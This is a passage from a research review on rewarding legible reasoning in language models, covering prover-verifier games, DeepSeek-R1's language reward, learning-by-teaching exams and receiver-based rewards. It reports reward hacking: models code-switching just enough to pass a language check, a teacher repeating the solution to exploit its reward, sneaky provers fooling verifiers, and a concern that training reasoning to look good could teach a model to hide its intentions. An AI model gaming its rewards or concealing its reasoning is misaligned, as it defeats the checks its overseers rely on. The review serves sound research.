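The researchers changed the definition of completeness to match. In OpenAI's game, a complete prover is always right. Under their definition, the verifier only has to accept the translator's solutions when they are right, so a translator can be complete even if the solver makes mistakes.

They trained the translator and verifier for eight rounds and tested everything on 1,024 grade-school problems. They also reproduced the ordinary game with the same models.

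| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The solver and translator together got about one problem fewer right than the solver alone, so there was practically no tax. The ordinary game raised accuracy by 12.7 points, only 27 percent of the solver's 47.4-point gain. So the tax OpenAI found with private models also appears with open ones, and was larger here. Kim and Lee also changed the prompts and the reinforcement learning method, and gave the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training, so the larger tax may not be due to the models.

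### Keeping an answer and improving it

The solver finishes before the translator starts, so the translator can't help it reason. This is similar to a model answering first and explaining afterwards.

The reward also penalizes the translator for correcting mistakes. Suppose a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The right answer is 168, but the solver stops after multiplying and answers 126. If the translator adds the missing step and writes 168, it gets a fixed penalty of 2 for changing the answer, even though 168 is right. The prompt also includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Given this penalty and instruction, it is unsurprising that the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of test problems.

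Accuracy could improve only if the translator did not follow its instructions or the system used the verifier in another way, such as sending the problem back to the solver whenever the verifier rejected the translation. The experiment did not include this kind of selection by the audience.

Kim and Lee did not test any human readers, so it is unclear whether the translations are legible. They report that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and give several solutions to the library problem as examples. The faithful translator's solution from the last round calculates that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without adding the two numbers. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives 126. The reader has to supply the missing addition to tell which is right. This is only one example, but it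 suggests that a solution can get shorter by leaving out a step the reader needs.

The experiment also doesn't show why the ordinary game did so badly. A single model may not easily learn to be both correct and checkable. Or the ordinary prover may have done badly because it began its legible solution without working the problem out first. Kim and Lee mention the second possibility and suggest letting the prover reason before it writes. If a prover trained that way reached 57 percent, separating the solver from the translator would be unnecessary.

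If a model reasons privately before it answers, a developer could reward only the final answer for being legible. Kirchner and colleagues see another advantage in not training the reasoning to look good, since that training might teach the model to hide its intentions.

### Rewarding a single language

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a much simpler reward for legibility in a widely used model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages of its original training data.

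For the next model, R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

If the target language is English and 60 words of a 400-word chain of thought are Chinese, the language reward is 340/400, or 0.85. The training program adds this number to the rest of the reward. No model checks whether the reasoning makes sense, so a chain of thought written entirely in English would score 1 even if it were incomprehensible.

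To measure the effect of this reward, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and accuracy in coding was slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. The loss of accuracy was much smaller than in OpenAI's game, but this reward also required less of the model, which only had to reason in one language.

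The full-sized model went through several more stages of training, which make the effect of legibility harder to isolate.

| Test | R1-Zero | After copying readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
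| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Accuracy in mathematics fell sharply after the model learned to copy a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the drop on AIME to the small number of examples. Further training reversed the AIME drop, but R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose at every stage, but its scores on two other coding tests fell after it copied the readable examples, before rising later. Each stage also changed the training data or other rewards, so the experiment on the smaller model is better evidence of how much the language reward reduces accuracy.

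The cost can be higher for readers of other languages. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models told to reason in Yoruba mostly ignored the instruction, and forcing them to comply made their answers much less accurate. *LANG* (2026) reports that one prompting method raised the share of a small model's reasoning in the question's language from 23.3 to 85.1 percent, but lowered accuracy by 11.3 percent. Models have seen far more English than Yoruba, so they probably reason worse in Yoruba whoever is reading. Training the model with hints in several languages improved its reasoning without making it less consistent, so some of this cost is avoidable.

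A model can also earn a reward for reasoning in the question's language without becoming legible. The method in *Think Natively* (2025) deducts 1 point if a program detects any other language in the model's reasoning or answer. It also rewards reasoning that matches what the model would write in English. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that models trained this way often mixed in English and Chinese, using just enough of the required language to pass the check. One example combines garbled Thai with formulas and scraps of English, and neither a Thai nor an English reader could follow it.

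### Can clarity be free?

More recent experiments suggest that rewarding clear reasoning doesn't have to lower accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning contains enough information to determine its answer. They removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model, the verifier, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. If the verifier gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient and scored 1; otherwise it scored 0.

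They first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for correct answers alone on 40 kinds of puzzle. Its reasoning became less sufficient on 17 of them. On some, the model improved about as much when it wasn't allowed to write any reasoning, so it seems to have learned to get the answer without using what it wrote.

The researchers then added the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. The reasoning became easier to verify, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. The reasoning was still easier to verify under a stricter measure that removed restatements of the question, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question into its reasoning.

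This counts against the idea that legibility always reduces accuracy, but the audience was not weak. Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the verifier because a strong model can make use of sophisticated reasoning. It can also fill in missing steps that a weaker one could not. Reasoning can be sufficient but wrong, as long as it leads the verifier to the same wrong answer both times. The sufficiency score therefore does not indicate which answers are right, and the researchers found that it did not reliably help with puzzles the model could hardly ever solve.

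A judge that looks for mistakes in a model's reasoning can give the model more to learn from than one that only marks the final answer. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a model together with a second model that scores short pieces of its reasoning, and reports that the first model's answers became more accurate. A low score for one step shows where a solution may have gone wrong, which a single score for the final answer doesn't. The benefit would then depend on how well the judge spots errors, and a weaker judge would presumably spot fewer.

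Yu and colleagues also raised accuracy by giving the model clear explanations to learn from. They chose eight kinds of puzzle on which the model's reasoning had been almost useless to the verifier, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out the steps as if teaching a student. Reinforcement learning alone took the small model to about 30 percent accuracy. When the model first learned to imitate the explanations, it finished at roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of examples. The researchers didn't test explanations that o3-mini had written in another style, so the teaching style may not have mattered. The training improved the small model that learned from the explanations but didn't change o3-mini, which wrote them.

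## Can a weaker model's success as a student make its teacher more accurate?

When one language model teaches another, researchers usually measure only what the student gains. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, for example, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) showed smaller models explanations from larger models and counted how many questions the smaller models then got right. The larger models' own answers stayed the same.

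If a student follows a teacher's worked solution and then fails on similar problems, the solution may be wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) try three ways of using such results. They use students' exam scores to choose among a teacher's answers, use the scores to train the teacher, and have the teacher revise its teaching examples after seeing students' mistakes.

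### Choosing an answer by exam

To choose an answer, the teacher first writes 256 solutions to the same problem. The student receives one of them in its prompt as a worked example, then tries three versions of the problem with different numbers, three times each, for a score out of nine. The researchers repeat this for all 256 solutions. Neither model's weights change during the process.

Suppose the problem is to find the price of an 80-dollar coat after a 20 percent discount and then a further 10 percent off the reduced price. The right answer is 57.60 dollars. A common mistake is to add the discounts and take 30 percent off, which gives 56 dollars. The marks below are invented.

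| Solution | Teacher's answer (dollars) | Student's exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 56 | 3/9 |
| 3 | 56 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 57.60 | 8/9 |
| 5 | 57.60 | 7/9 |

Self-consistency picks the most frequent answer, 56. Exam marks are higher for 57.60, because a student who copies the method of adding discounts gets most of the other versions wrong too.

Ning and colleagues use the marks to choose an answer in two ways. They either take the answer from the solution with the highest mark, here 8/9, or add up the marks for each answer, which gives 6/9 for 56 and 15/9 for 57.60. The total still depends partly on how often the teacher gives an answer. If the teacher had written 56 ten times, with a mark of 2/9 each time, its total of 20/9 would have exceeded 15/9, and the wrong answer would have been chosen.

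They tested the method on 181 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the results of adding up the marks.

| Teacher | Student | Most frequent answer | Answer chosen by exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 91.71% | 96.69% |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA3-8B | 91.71% | 95.03% |
| GPT-3.5 | LLaMA3-8B | 77.90% | 83.43% |
| GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | 77.90% | 83.43% |
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B | 81.77% | 87.85% |
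| LLaMA3-70B | Mistral-7B | 81.77% | 85.08% |
| LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-8B | 64.64% | 82.87% |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | 40.88% | 53.59% |

At best, GPT-4o gets 175 problems right instead of 166, a score of 96.69 percent. Ning and colleagues also compare this score with the 87.84 percent it gets when it answers only once, but almost half of that larger gain comes from taking the most frequent of 256 answers, which doesn't require a student.

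The improvement doesn't seem to come from the extra computation, although giving 256 solutions nine exam attempts each requires 2,304 student answers per problem. With only 24 solutions, the teacher and student together write 240 answers per problem, fewer than the 256 that self-consistency used, and GPT-4o still reached about 94 percent. For some weaker teachers, however, the gain with 24 solutions was too small to distinguish from chance.

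### The exam has an answer key

This method is a form of selection by the audience. It is as if Ana's brother tried each of her explanations on new problems, and someone who knew the answers marked his work. To grade the exam, the researchers need the right answers to three near-copies of the problem, while self-consistency uses none. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of having a student from the benefit of having those answers.

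A fairer comparison would give the teacher the same information without the student. For instance, the researchers could put the three versions and their answers in the teacher's prompt, let it write its 256 solutions, and take the most frequent answer. If that also reached 96 percent, the student would be unnecessary.

The near-copies are also hard to replace. Ning and colleagues instead used the two most similar problems from a large training set as the exam. For the 5 percent of problems with the closest matches, exam selection improved on self-consistency by a relative 24 percent. For problems without a close match, it could make the results worse. A student that has just read how to combine discounts may fail a geometry problem whether or not the explanation was correct. Someone with a new problem will seldom have three solved versions of it, so the method is less useful in practice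 than in these experiments.

Even a well-matched exam tests the method and not the answer. Suppose the teacher correctly takes 20 percent off the coat and then 10 percent off the result, but miscalculates the last step and writes 56.70. A student can still learn the right method from this solution and get full marks, so choosing the solution with the highest mark could select a wrong answer. Adding up the marks for each answer gives some protection, because careless mistakes tend to produce many different wrong answers, each with a small total. This may be why adding up worked better in most of the comparisons.

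### Does the student have to be weaker?

In Ning and colleagues' experiments, models also improved by teaching students as strong as themselves or stronger, although the researchers present their results partly as evidence that strong models can improve by teaching weak ones. LLaMA3-8B made the largest gain in the table, 18 points, by teaching itself, and Mistral-7B gained 13 points by teaching a stronger model. On a smaller set of 70 problems, GPT-4 got 47 right by self-consistency and 51 by exam selection, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the student.

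GPT-4o gained more with GPT-4o mini as its student than with the weaker LLaMA3-8B, but the difference was only three problems out of 181. With 24 solutions, the two students were nearly level, at 94.36 and 94.14 percent, and these figures varied by almost a point depending on which solutions the researchers drew. The results give no sign that a weaker student is better, and the differences are too small to show that a stronger one is.

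Results from programming problems are less favourable to weak students. The teacher wrote eight programs for each problem, and the student's exam consisted of other problems from the same collection. The researchers ran the chosen program on hidden tests. The table shows average results for GPT-3.5 over all 18 problems in three collections. In the second row, the models had one chance to find and fix bugs in both the teacher's and the student's programs.

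| | Average program | Chosen with GPT-3.5 as student | Chosen with LLaMA3-8B as student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without bug fixing | 54% of tests passed | 78% | 53% |
| With bug fixing | 58% | 79% | 69% |

Without bug fixing, using the weaker student, LLaMA3-8B, to choose a program was no better than picking one at random. On one problem, about the number of ways people can wear different hats, the program chosen this way failed every hidden test, while the one chosen with GPT-3.5 as its own student passed 92 percent. A student that forgets to import a library fails the exam however good the lesson was, so its marks are a poor measure of the teacher. Fixing such bugs made LLaMA3-8B's marks more informative, though still less so than GPT-3.5's.

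LLaMA3-8B also comes from a different family of models, and Ning and colleagues think this matters because students follow worked examples more closely when a related model wrote them. Two of their other results support this. When LLaMA3-8B was the teacher, the stronger but unrelated GPT-3.5 was a less useful student than LLaMA3-8B itself. Teaching the weaker LLaMA3-8B also raised LLaMA3-70B's share of hidden tests passed from 63 to 80 percent on five problems about games.

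A student's level could still matter in another way, because exam marks are most informative about a lesson when the student's success depends on it. A student that can solve the whole exam without help will get full marks even after a bad lesson, and one that can't solve any of it even after a good lesson will get none. For GPT-4o, the most useful student may well be a weaker one, but one suited to the exam's difficulty rather than the weakest available.

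The student must also use the teacher's example. When LLaMA3-8B saw only the teacher's program, 43 percent of its own programs looked the same as if it had seen no example. Adding the teacher's explanation cut that to 2 percent. The teacher had already finished reasoning by then, so the explanation makes the exam work by helping the student follow the method.

### Training the teacher on exam marks

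Exam selection raises immediate accuracy but leaves the teacher as it was. To improve later accuracy, Ning and colleagues trained the teacher with direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model pairs of its own solutions and makes the preferred one more probable. They had LLaMA3-8B write 32 solutions to each of 1,564 problems and scored each solution as follows:

score = 0.5 × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) + 0.5 × exam mark

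They trained only on pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.3. A wrong solution can therefore never be preferred to a right one, because a wrong solution scores at most 0.5, even with a perfect exam mark, and a right solution scores at least 0.5. If both solutions are right, or both are wrong, their exam marks must differ by more than 0.6, as 8/9 and 2/9 do.

The exam marks can thus distinguish between two solutions when the correctness of their answers cannot. In one pair, both solutions correctly found that −49 divided by 7 is −7. One used the fact that 7 times −7 is −49. The other repeatedly subtracted 7 from 49 until it reached zero, and scored lower. The procedure can also rank one wrong answer above another because the reasoning behind it is better.

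The original model solved 29.0 percent of 500 test problems. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.4 percent, and training that included exam marks raised it to 32.2 percent. This is a better comparison than the one with self-consistency, because both trained versions learned from the right answers to the training problems. But the exam version also used the answers to the near-copies, and it solved only nine more problems. Ning and colleagues don't report how much these results would vary if they repeated the training, so the difference could be due to chance.

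The student in this experiment was also LLaMA3-8B, so the experiment doesn't test a weaker audience. If the result holds up, it is evidence that a model can learn from how well its explanations work as examples for itself.

### Learning from students' mistakes

The third method is the closest to what a human teacher might do. The teacher, LLaMA3-70B, writes eight labelled examples for a task such as deciding whether a text makes a faulty generalisation. Students use the examples to classify other texts. The teacher then reads the texts they misclassified, suggests why the examples misled them, and writes new sets of examples. After each of five rounds, the researchers keep the sets that make the teacher itself most accurate on training texts.

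In one round, a student classified the argument "We haven't proven aliens didn't create life on earth, so aliens created life" as a faulty generalisation, when it is actually an argument from ignorance. The teacher suggested that the double negative had confused the student, and its revised examples included the claim that reported sightings of ghosts don't prove that ghosts exist.

The researchers used this task and a second one, detecting false political statements. They measured the teacher's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The table gives averages over 14 runs, with standard deviations.

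| Students | False statements, round 1 | False statements, round 5 | Faulty generalisations, round 1 | Faulty generalisations, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B (the teacher) | 61.08 ± 1.29 | 63.96 ± 1.19 | 81.39 ± 0.34 | 82.34 ± 0.22 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 62.24 ± 1.30 | 65.41 ± 0.75 | 82.44 ± 0.26 | 82.72 ± 0.22 |
| Both of these and Mistral-7B | 63.66 ± 1.48 | 67.09 ± 0.56 | 82.38 ± 0.28 | 82.29 ± 0.22 |

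The paper's best evidence that a weaker student can help is that the teacher did better after teaching LLaMA3-8B than after teaching itself in nine of the ten comparisons across rounds and tasks. The exception was the fourth round on false statements. With three students, the final score on false statements was about three points higher than with the teacher alone, but there was no such advantage on faulty generalisations.

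Ning and colleagues think different students help because they make different mistakes. They found that many of the teacher's errors had the same causes as the students' errors, such as trouble with humour or with conversations between several speakers. A weaker model may reveal such problems by failing more often. But a different model of equal strength might reveal them too, and the researchers did not try one.

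The students also have a limited role. Their failures suggest what to change, but changes are kept or discarded based on the teacher's own accuracy on labelled texts. The improvement is in the examples, so the teacher loses it when they are removed from the prompt.

### Rewarding reasoning that another model can finish

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, use another model's success to train a reasoner directly. The model in training writes a full solution. A program cuts it off at a random point, between 30 and 90 percent of the way through, and a second model, the receiver, tries to finish it. The receiver's weights stay fixed. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the reward is:

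reward = 0.1 × (1 if the model's own answer is right) + 1 × (1 if the receiver's answer is right)

| Model's own answer | Receiver's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A model that sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last line can therefore receive ten times as much reward as one that gets the right answer through reasoning no other model can continue.

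Ning and colleagues point out that an earlier method, Math-Shepherd, scored unfinished reasoning in a similar way. It rated steps in a solution by how often another model could get from there to the right answer. Lee and colleagues apply the idea to training a model to write reasoning that other models can use.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 mathematics problems, with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the receiver. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems with a reward only for right answers. Both versions used an answer key, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the exam experiment. The table shows how often a single answer was right and how often the most common of 64 answers was right.

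| Test | Single answer: before training | Single answer: ordinary training | Single answer: with receiver | Most frequent of 64: ordinary training | Most frequent of 64: with receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
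| AMC 2023 (competition) | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

The model trained with a receiver did better on every test, including graduate-level science questions, where it scored 34.8 percent against 33.0. Some of the differences are very small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the 3.2-point difference there is about one problem. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues report 76.2 percent for ordinary training in their main comparison but 76.8 in another, and the advantage almost disappears when measured against the second figure.

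Extra computation can't explain the results. The receiver added about 7 percent to the computation in each training step, but the model reached 76.8 percent on MATH-500 with about a third less total computation than ordinary training used to reach 76.2 percent.

In OpenAI's prover-verifier game, training a model to convince a weaker one made it less accurate, but Qwen did not lose accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that they grade the receiver's answer against the answer key, so a persuasive but wrong solution that misleads the receiver gets no reward. A verifier fooled by the same solution can give it a high score.

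The receiver may also help by making the reward more informative. GRPO, the training method in both versions, gets no training signal from a problem when all the attempts receive the same reward. Even if every attempt ends with the right answer, or every attempt with a wrong one, the receiver can succeed with some and fail with others, so their rewards differ. The receiver doesn't have to be weaker to provide this benefit.

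### Which receiver works best?

Lee and colleagues tried three receivers, all smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Receiver | Single answer | Most frequent of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74.0% | 82.0% |

Training with the smallest receiver led to the most accurate single answers, by 0.6 points, while training with the larger Qwen receiver led to the best results when the most frequent answer was used. With the unrelated Llama model as receiver, single answers were less accurate than after ordinary training. As in Ning's programming experiments, whether the two models are related seems to matter more than which is stronger. Lee and colleagues did not test a receiver as strong as the model in training, so we can't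 tell from their results whether a weaker receiver is better than an equal one.

The method also did worse than ordinary training on single answers when a Llama model was trained with a smaller Llama as its receiver. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 24.8 percent to 45.0 percent with the method and to 50.0 percent with ordinary training. But when the model answered each problem 64 times, its most frequent answer was right 63.4 percent of the time with the method, compared with 59.8 percent with ordinary training.

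These results are compatible because a model can be right less often overall while its most frequent answer is right on more problems. Suppose one model always solves 70 of 100 problems and never solves the other 30. It scores 70 percent whether we take a single answer to each problem or the most frequent of many. Another model is right 60 percent of the time on every problem. It scores lower on single answers, but given enough attempts, its most frequent answer is right on all 100 problems. Whether the receiver made Llama more accurate therefore depends on whether the user takes a single answer or the most frequent of many.

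A possible objection to the reward is that the receiver can just copy the answer if the solution states it before the cut. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, found that such copying explains much of the success on AIME problems when the receiver must answer at once. When the receiver may keep reasoning, as in Lee's training, it also benefits from partial reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that their model's reasoning was more useful to the receiver even when it saw only the first 10 to 30 percent, where the answer is less likely to appear.

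A stronger model could probably serve as the receiver too. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) reports that a teacher model became less likely to find the right answer the more of a student's reasoning it had to continue. If bad reasoning can mislead even a more capable model, a stronger receiver's failure can also be a sign of bad reasoning.

### Teachers that already know the answer

A model can also become a better teacher without becoming a better problem solver. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give the teacher both the problem and its solution, and train it to explain how to get from one to the other. They reward explanations that raise the probability a student model gives to the solution. For example, if the student gives each word of the solution a probability of 0.5 after a poor explanation and 0.9 after a good one, the solution's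 average log-probability per word rises from −0.69 to −0.11.

The teacher could exploit this reward by putting the solution in the explanation. To prevent this, Cetin and colleagues subtract a penalty:

reward = student's log-probability for the solution − 3 × gap between teacher and student

The gap measures how much the teacher's probabilities for the words of the explanation differ from those of the student, which hasn't seen the solution. It is large when the teacher writes something that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer. Both parts of the reward also include a small term for the worst single word. When the researchers removed the penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students did worse than they had before any teaching.

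The teacher's explanations were very effective with the penalty. The researchers trained students on about 17,000 problems with explanations and averaged the students' scores on three mathematics and science tests.

| Source of explanations | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, after editing by another model | 46.6% | 71.5% |
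| Trained teacher with 7 billion parameters | 49.5% | 73.2% |

The smaller student started as a copy of the teacher's original model and improved by ten points by learning from the explanations, much as Zhou and colleagues' model learned from its own explanations of known answers. Cetin and colleagues don't report whether the teacher itself got better at solving problems without seeing the solution, so it's unclear whether getting better at explaining also made it better at solving them. The student that supplied the reward was also about the same size as the teacher, so it wasn't a weaker audience.

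Students' gains don't reliably show how accurate their teacher is. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that students trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning outperformed those trained on DeepSeek-R1's by an average of 1.9 percent in coding and 2.6 percent in mathematics, even though DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on average and led by 23 percent on one of the tests. Ning's exams avoid this difficulty by comparing solutions from the same teacher to the same problem.

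Some methods call a model a "teacher" but don't use a student's results. In Han, Liu and colleagues' *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), the teacher receives the right answer to a question about a chest X-ray, and another model judges whether its explanation is better than those of an earlier version of the teacher. A separate model then learns by trying to write better reasoning than the teacher's.

### A weaker model as a contrast

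A weaker model can help a stronger one without being its student. In *LightReasoner*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the probabilities that a strong and a weak model give to possible next words in a solution. They then train the strong model further on the points where its advantage is greatest, to reinforce what it does better.

Suppose the two models are solving the coat problem and have just worked out that the first discount brings the price down to 64 dollars. If both write "dollars" next, the strong model learns little from that word. But if the strong model then takes 10 percent off 64 while the weak one takes it off 80, training concentrates on that step.

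Wang and colleagues report that their method, which uses no answer key, improved accuracy by up to 28.1 percent across seven tests. The second model's weakness matters because two identical models would make identical predictions and provide no contrast. But the weak model doesn't read an explanation or learn anything, and the strong model doesn't have to produce anything the weak one can understand.

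## Are the most accurate models the easiest for weaker ones to follow?

Developers train most reasoning models without considering weaker readers, but researchers can still give such a model's reasoning to a small model and measure how well the small model does with it. If the most accurate models were also the easiest to follow, reasoning well and explaining well might naturally go together.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measure transfer utility, which is how well a weaker model answers when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. They take a chain of thought that led to a correct answer, cut it after every third sentence, and have a small model continue from each cut. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for this kind of success during training, but this study involves no training.

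Let μ(x) be the share of problems a small reader gets right after seeing the first x percent of the reasoning, averaged over the readers. With cuts grouped into steps of 2 percent, the formula is:

transfer utility = [μ(2) + μ(4) + … + μ(100)] / 50

The invented figures below use only three cuts and show how often a small reader might solve problems like the one about the discounted coat.

| How the stronger model writes | After a third | After two-thirds | After all of it | Transfer utility |
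|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out one discount at a time | 30% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Leaves the key step until the end | 10% | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| States the answer, then justifies it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The reader does equally well with all three complete solutions, so the measure depends on how early the useful material appears. Like Lee and colleagues' reward, it scores a model higher for giving the answer away, as in the last row. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the readers' first right answers are spread through the reasoning. A model that states its answers at the start scores poorly on this second measure.

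### Twelve models and two small readers

The study used 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on three tests: MATH (5,000 competition problems), GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions) and LSAT (1,585 logic questions from law-school admission tests). The readers were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion).

More accurate models tended to be somewhat harder for the small readers to follow, but there were large exceptions. Across the 36 combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The table shows eight of the 12 models, with length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

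| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy rank | Transfer utility rank | Average length on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 581 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 | 748 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 2,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 3,456 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 684 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 4,471 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 | 1,311 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 593 |

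GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, with the highest accuracy and nearly the lowest transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 don't, because they rank near the top on both. Magistral-Small is the hardest to follow despite middling accuracy.

### What lies behind the correlation

Much of the correlation comes from differences between the tests. The models were most accurate on MATH, where the small readers had to produce an answer themselves, and least accurate on GPQA, where the readers could pick an option and were sometimes right by luck. Pooling the tests therefore pairs high accuracy with low transfer utility, even if the two are unrelated among models on the same test. Roytburg and colleagues list the scores needed to calculate the correlation for each test separately.

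| Test | Average accuracy | Average transfer utility | Correlation across the 12 models | Correlation without leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83% | 45% | −0.25 | −0.51 |
| LSAT | 57% | 48% | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| GPQA | 50% | 55% | −0.13 | −0.46 |

With only 12 models, any of these correlations could be due to chance. The reported 95 percent confidence interval for the pooled figure, −0.42 to −0.36, accounts only for variation in the chains of thought sampled, so a different set of 12 models could give a very different result.

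The last column comes from their check for leaked answers. They built a detector to find where each chain of thought first states the right answer, then recalculated transfer utility using only the text before that point. Most models kept roughly the same rank, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT. Part of the score of this model, the most striking exception to the pattern, therefore came from stating answers early. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on every test. With leaked answers removed, there is stronger evidence that accurate models are harder to follow on MATH and GPQA, but no sign of this on LSAT.

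Length matters too, because the chains of thought are cut at percentages of their length. A tenth of OpenReasoning-32B's average chain on MATH is about 450 tokens, more than three-quarters of GPT-OSS-120B's average chain. Transfer utility correlates with length at 0.68, much more strongly than with accuracy. Adjusting for length barely changes the pooled correlation with accuracy, from −0.39 to −0.37, so length doesn't explain that negative correlation. But the adjusted and original model rankings correlate at only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, so a high rank on those tests may largely reflect how much a model writes.

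Each model could write at most 8,192 tokens, and this limit alone could also produce a negative correlation. On GPQA, OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens, so it probably often reached the limit before answering. It had the lowest accuracy on that test, 29 percent, and the highest transfer utility.

The main text and the appendix differ on which problems the small readers faced. In the main text, they faced only problems that all 12 models solved, while in the appendix they faced every problem solved by the model whose reasoning they read. The leak check on MATH fits the appendix, because it covered 49,991 correct solutions. QwQ-32B solved only 40 percent of the 5,000 problems, so a set that all 12 models had solved would contain at most about 24,000 solutions. If the appendix is right, readers of GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 96 percent, faced many hard problems that readers of QwQ-32B never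 saw, and they would have done worse on those problems however clear the reasoning was.

Even a firm correlation would not show that making a model clearer reduces its accuracy, because nobody made one of these models clearer and checked whether its accuracy changed. The models also differ in size, training data and developer. Roytburg and colleagues suspect that developers who train for short reasoning get models that skip steps a weaker reader needs, and they leave open whether a model could be trained to be both accurate and easy to follow. Experiments that deliberately change legibility, such as prover-verifier games, are better evidence of whether clarity reduces accuracy.

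### Following a solution and checking it

A small model that can continue a solution may still be unable to tell whether the solution is right. To test whether the two abilities go together, Roytburg and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini judge complete solutions, including wrong ones. On MATH problems that most of the models failed, it recognised 81 percent of DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions as wrong, but only 35 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. In general, it judged MATH solutions more accurately when they came from models with higher transfer utility. The same was true when another model planted an error in a correct solution, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

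On GPQA, there was no reliable link between a model's accuracy and how easily weaker models could follow it after adjusting for length. Phi-3-Mini's verdicts were little better than guesses, presumably because it doesn't know enough science. A reader can check arithmetic from the page alone but needs some knowledge of enzymes to check a claim about one.

### Ratings by a stronger model

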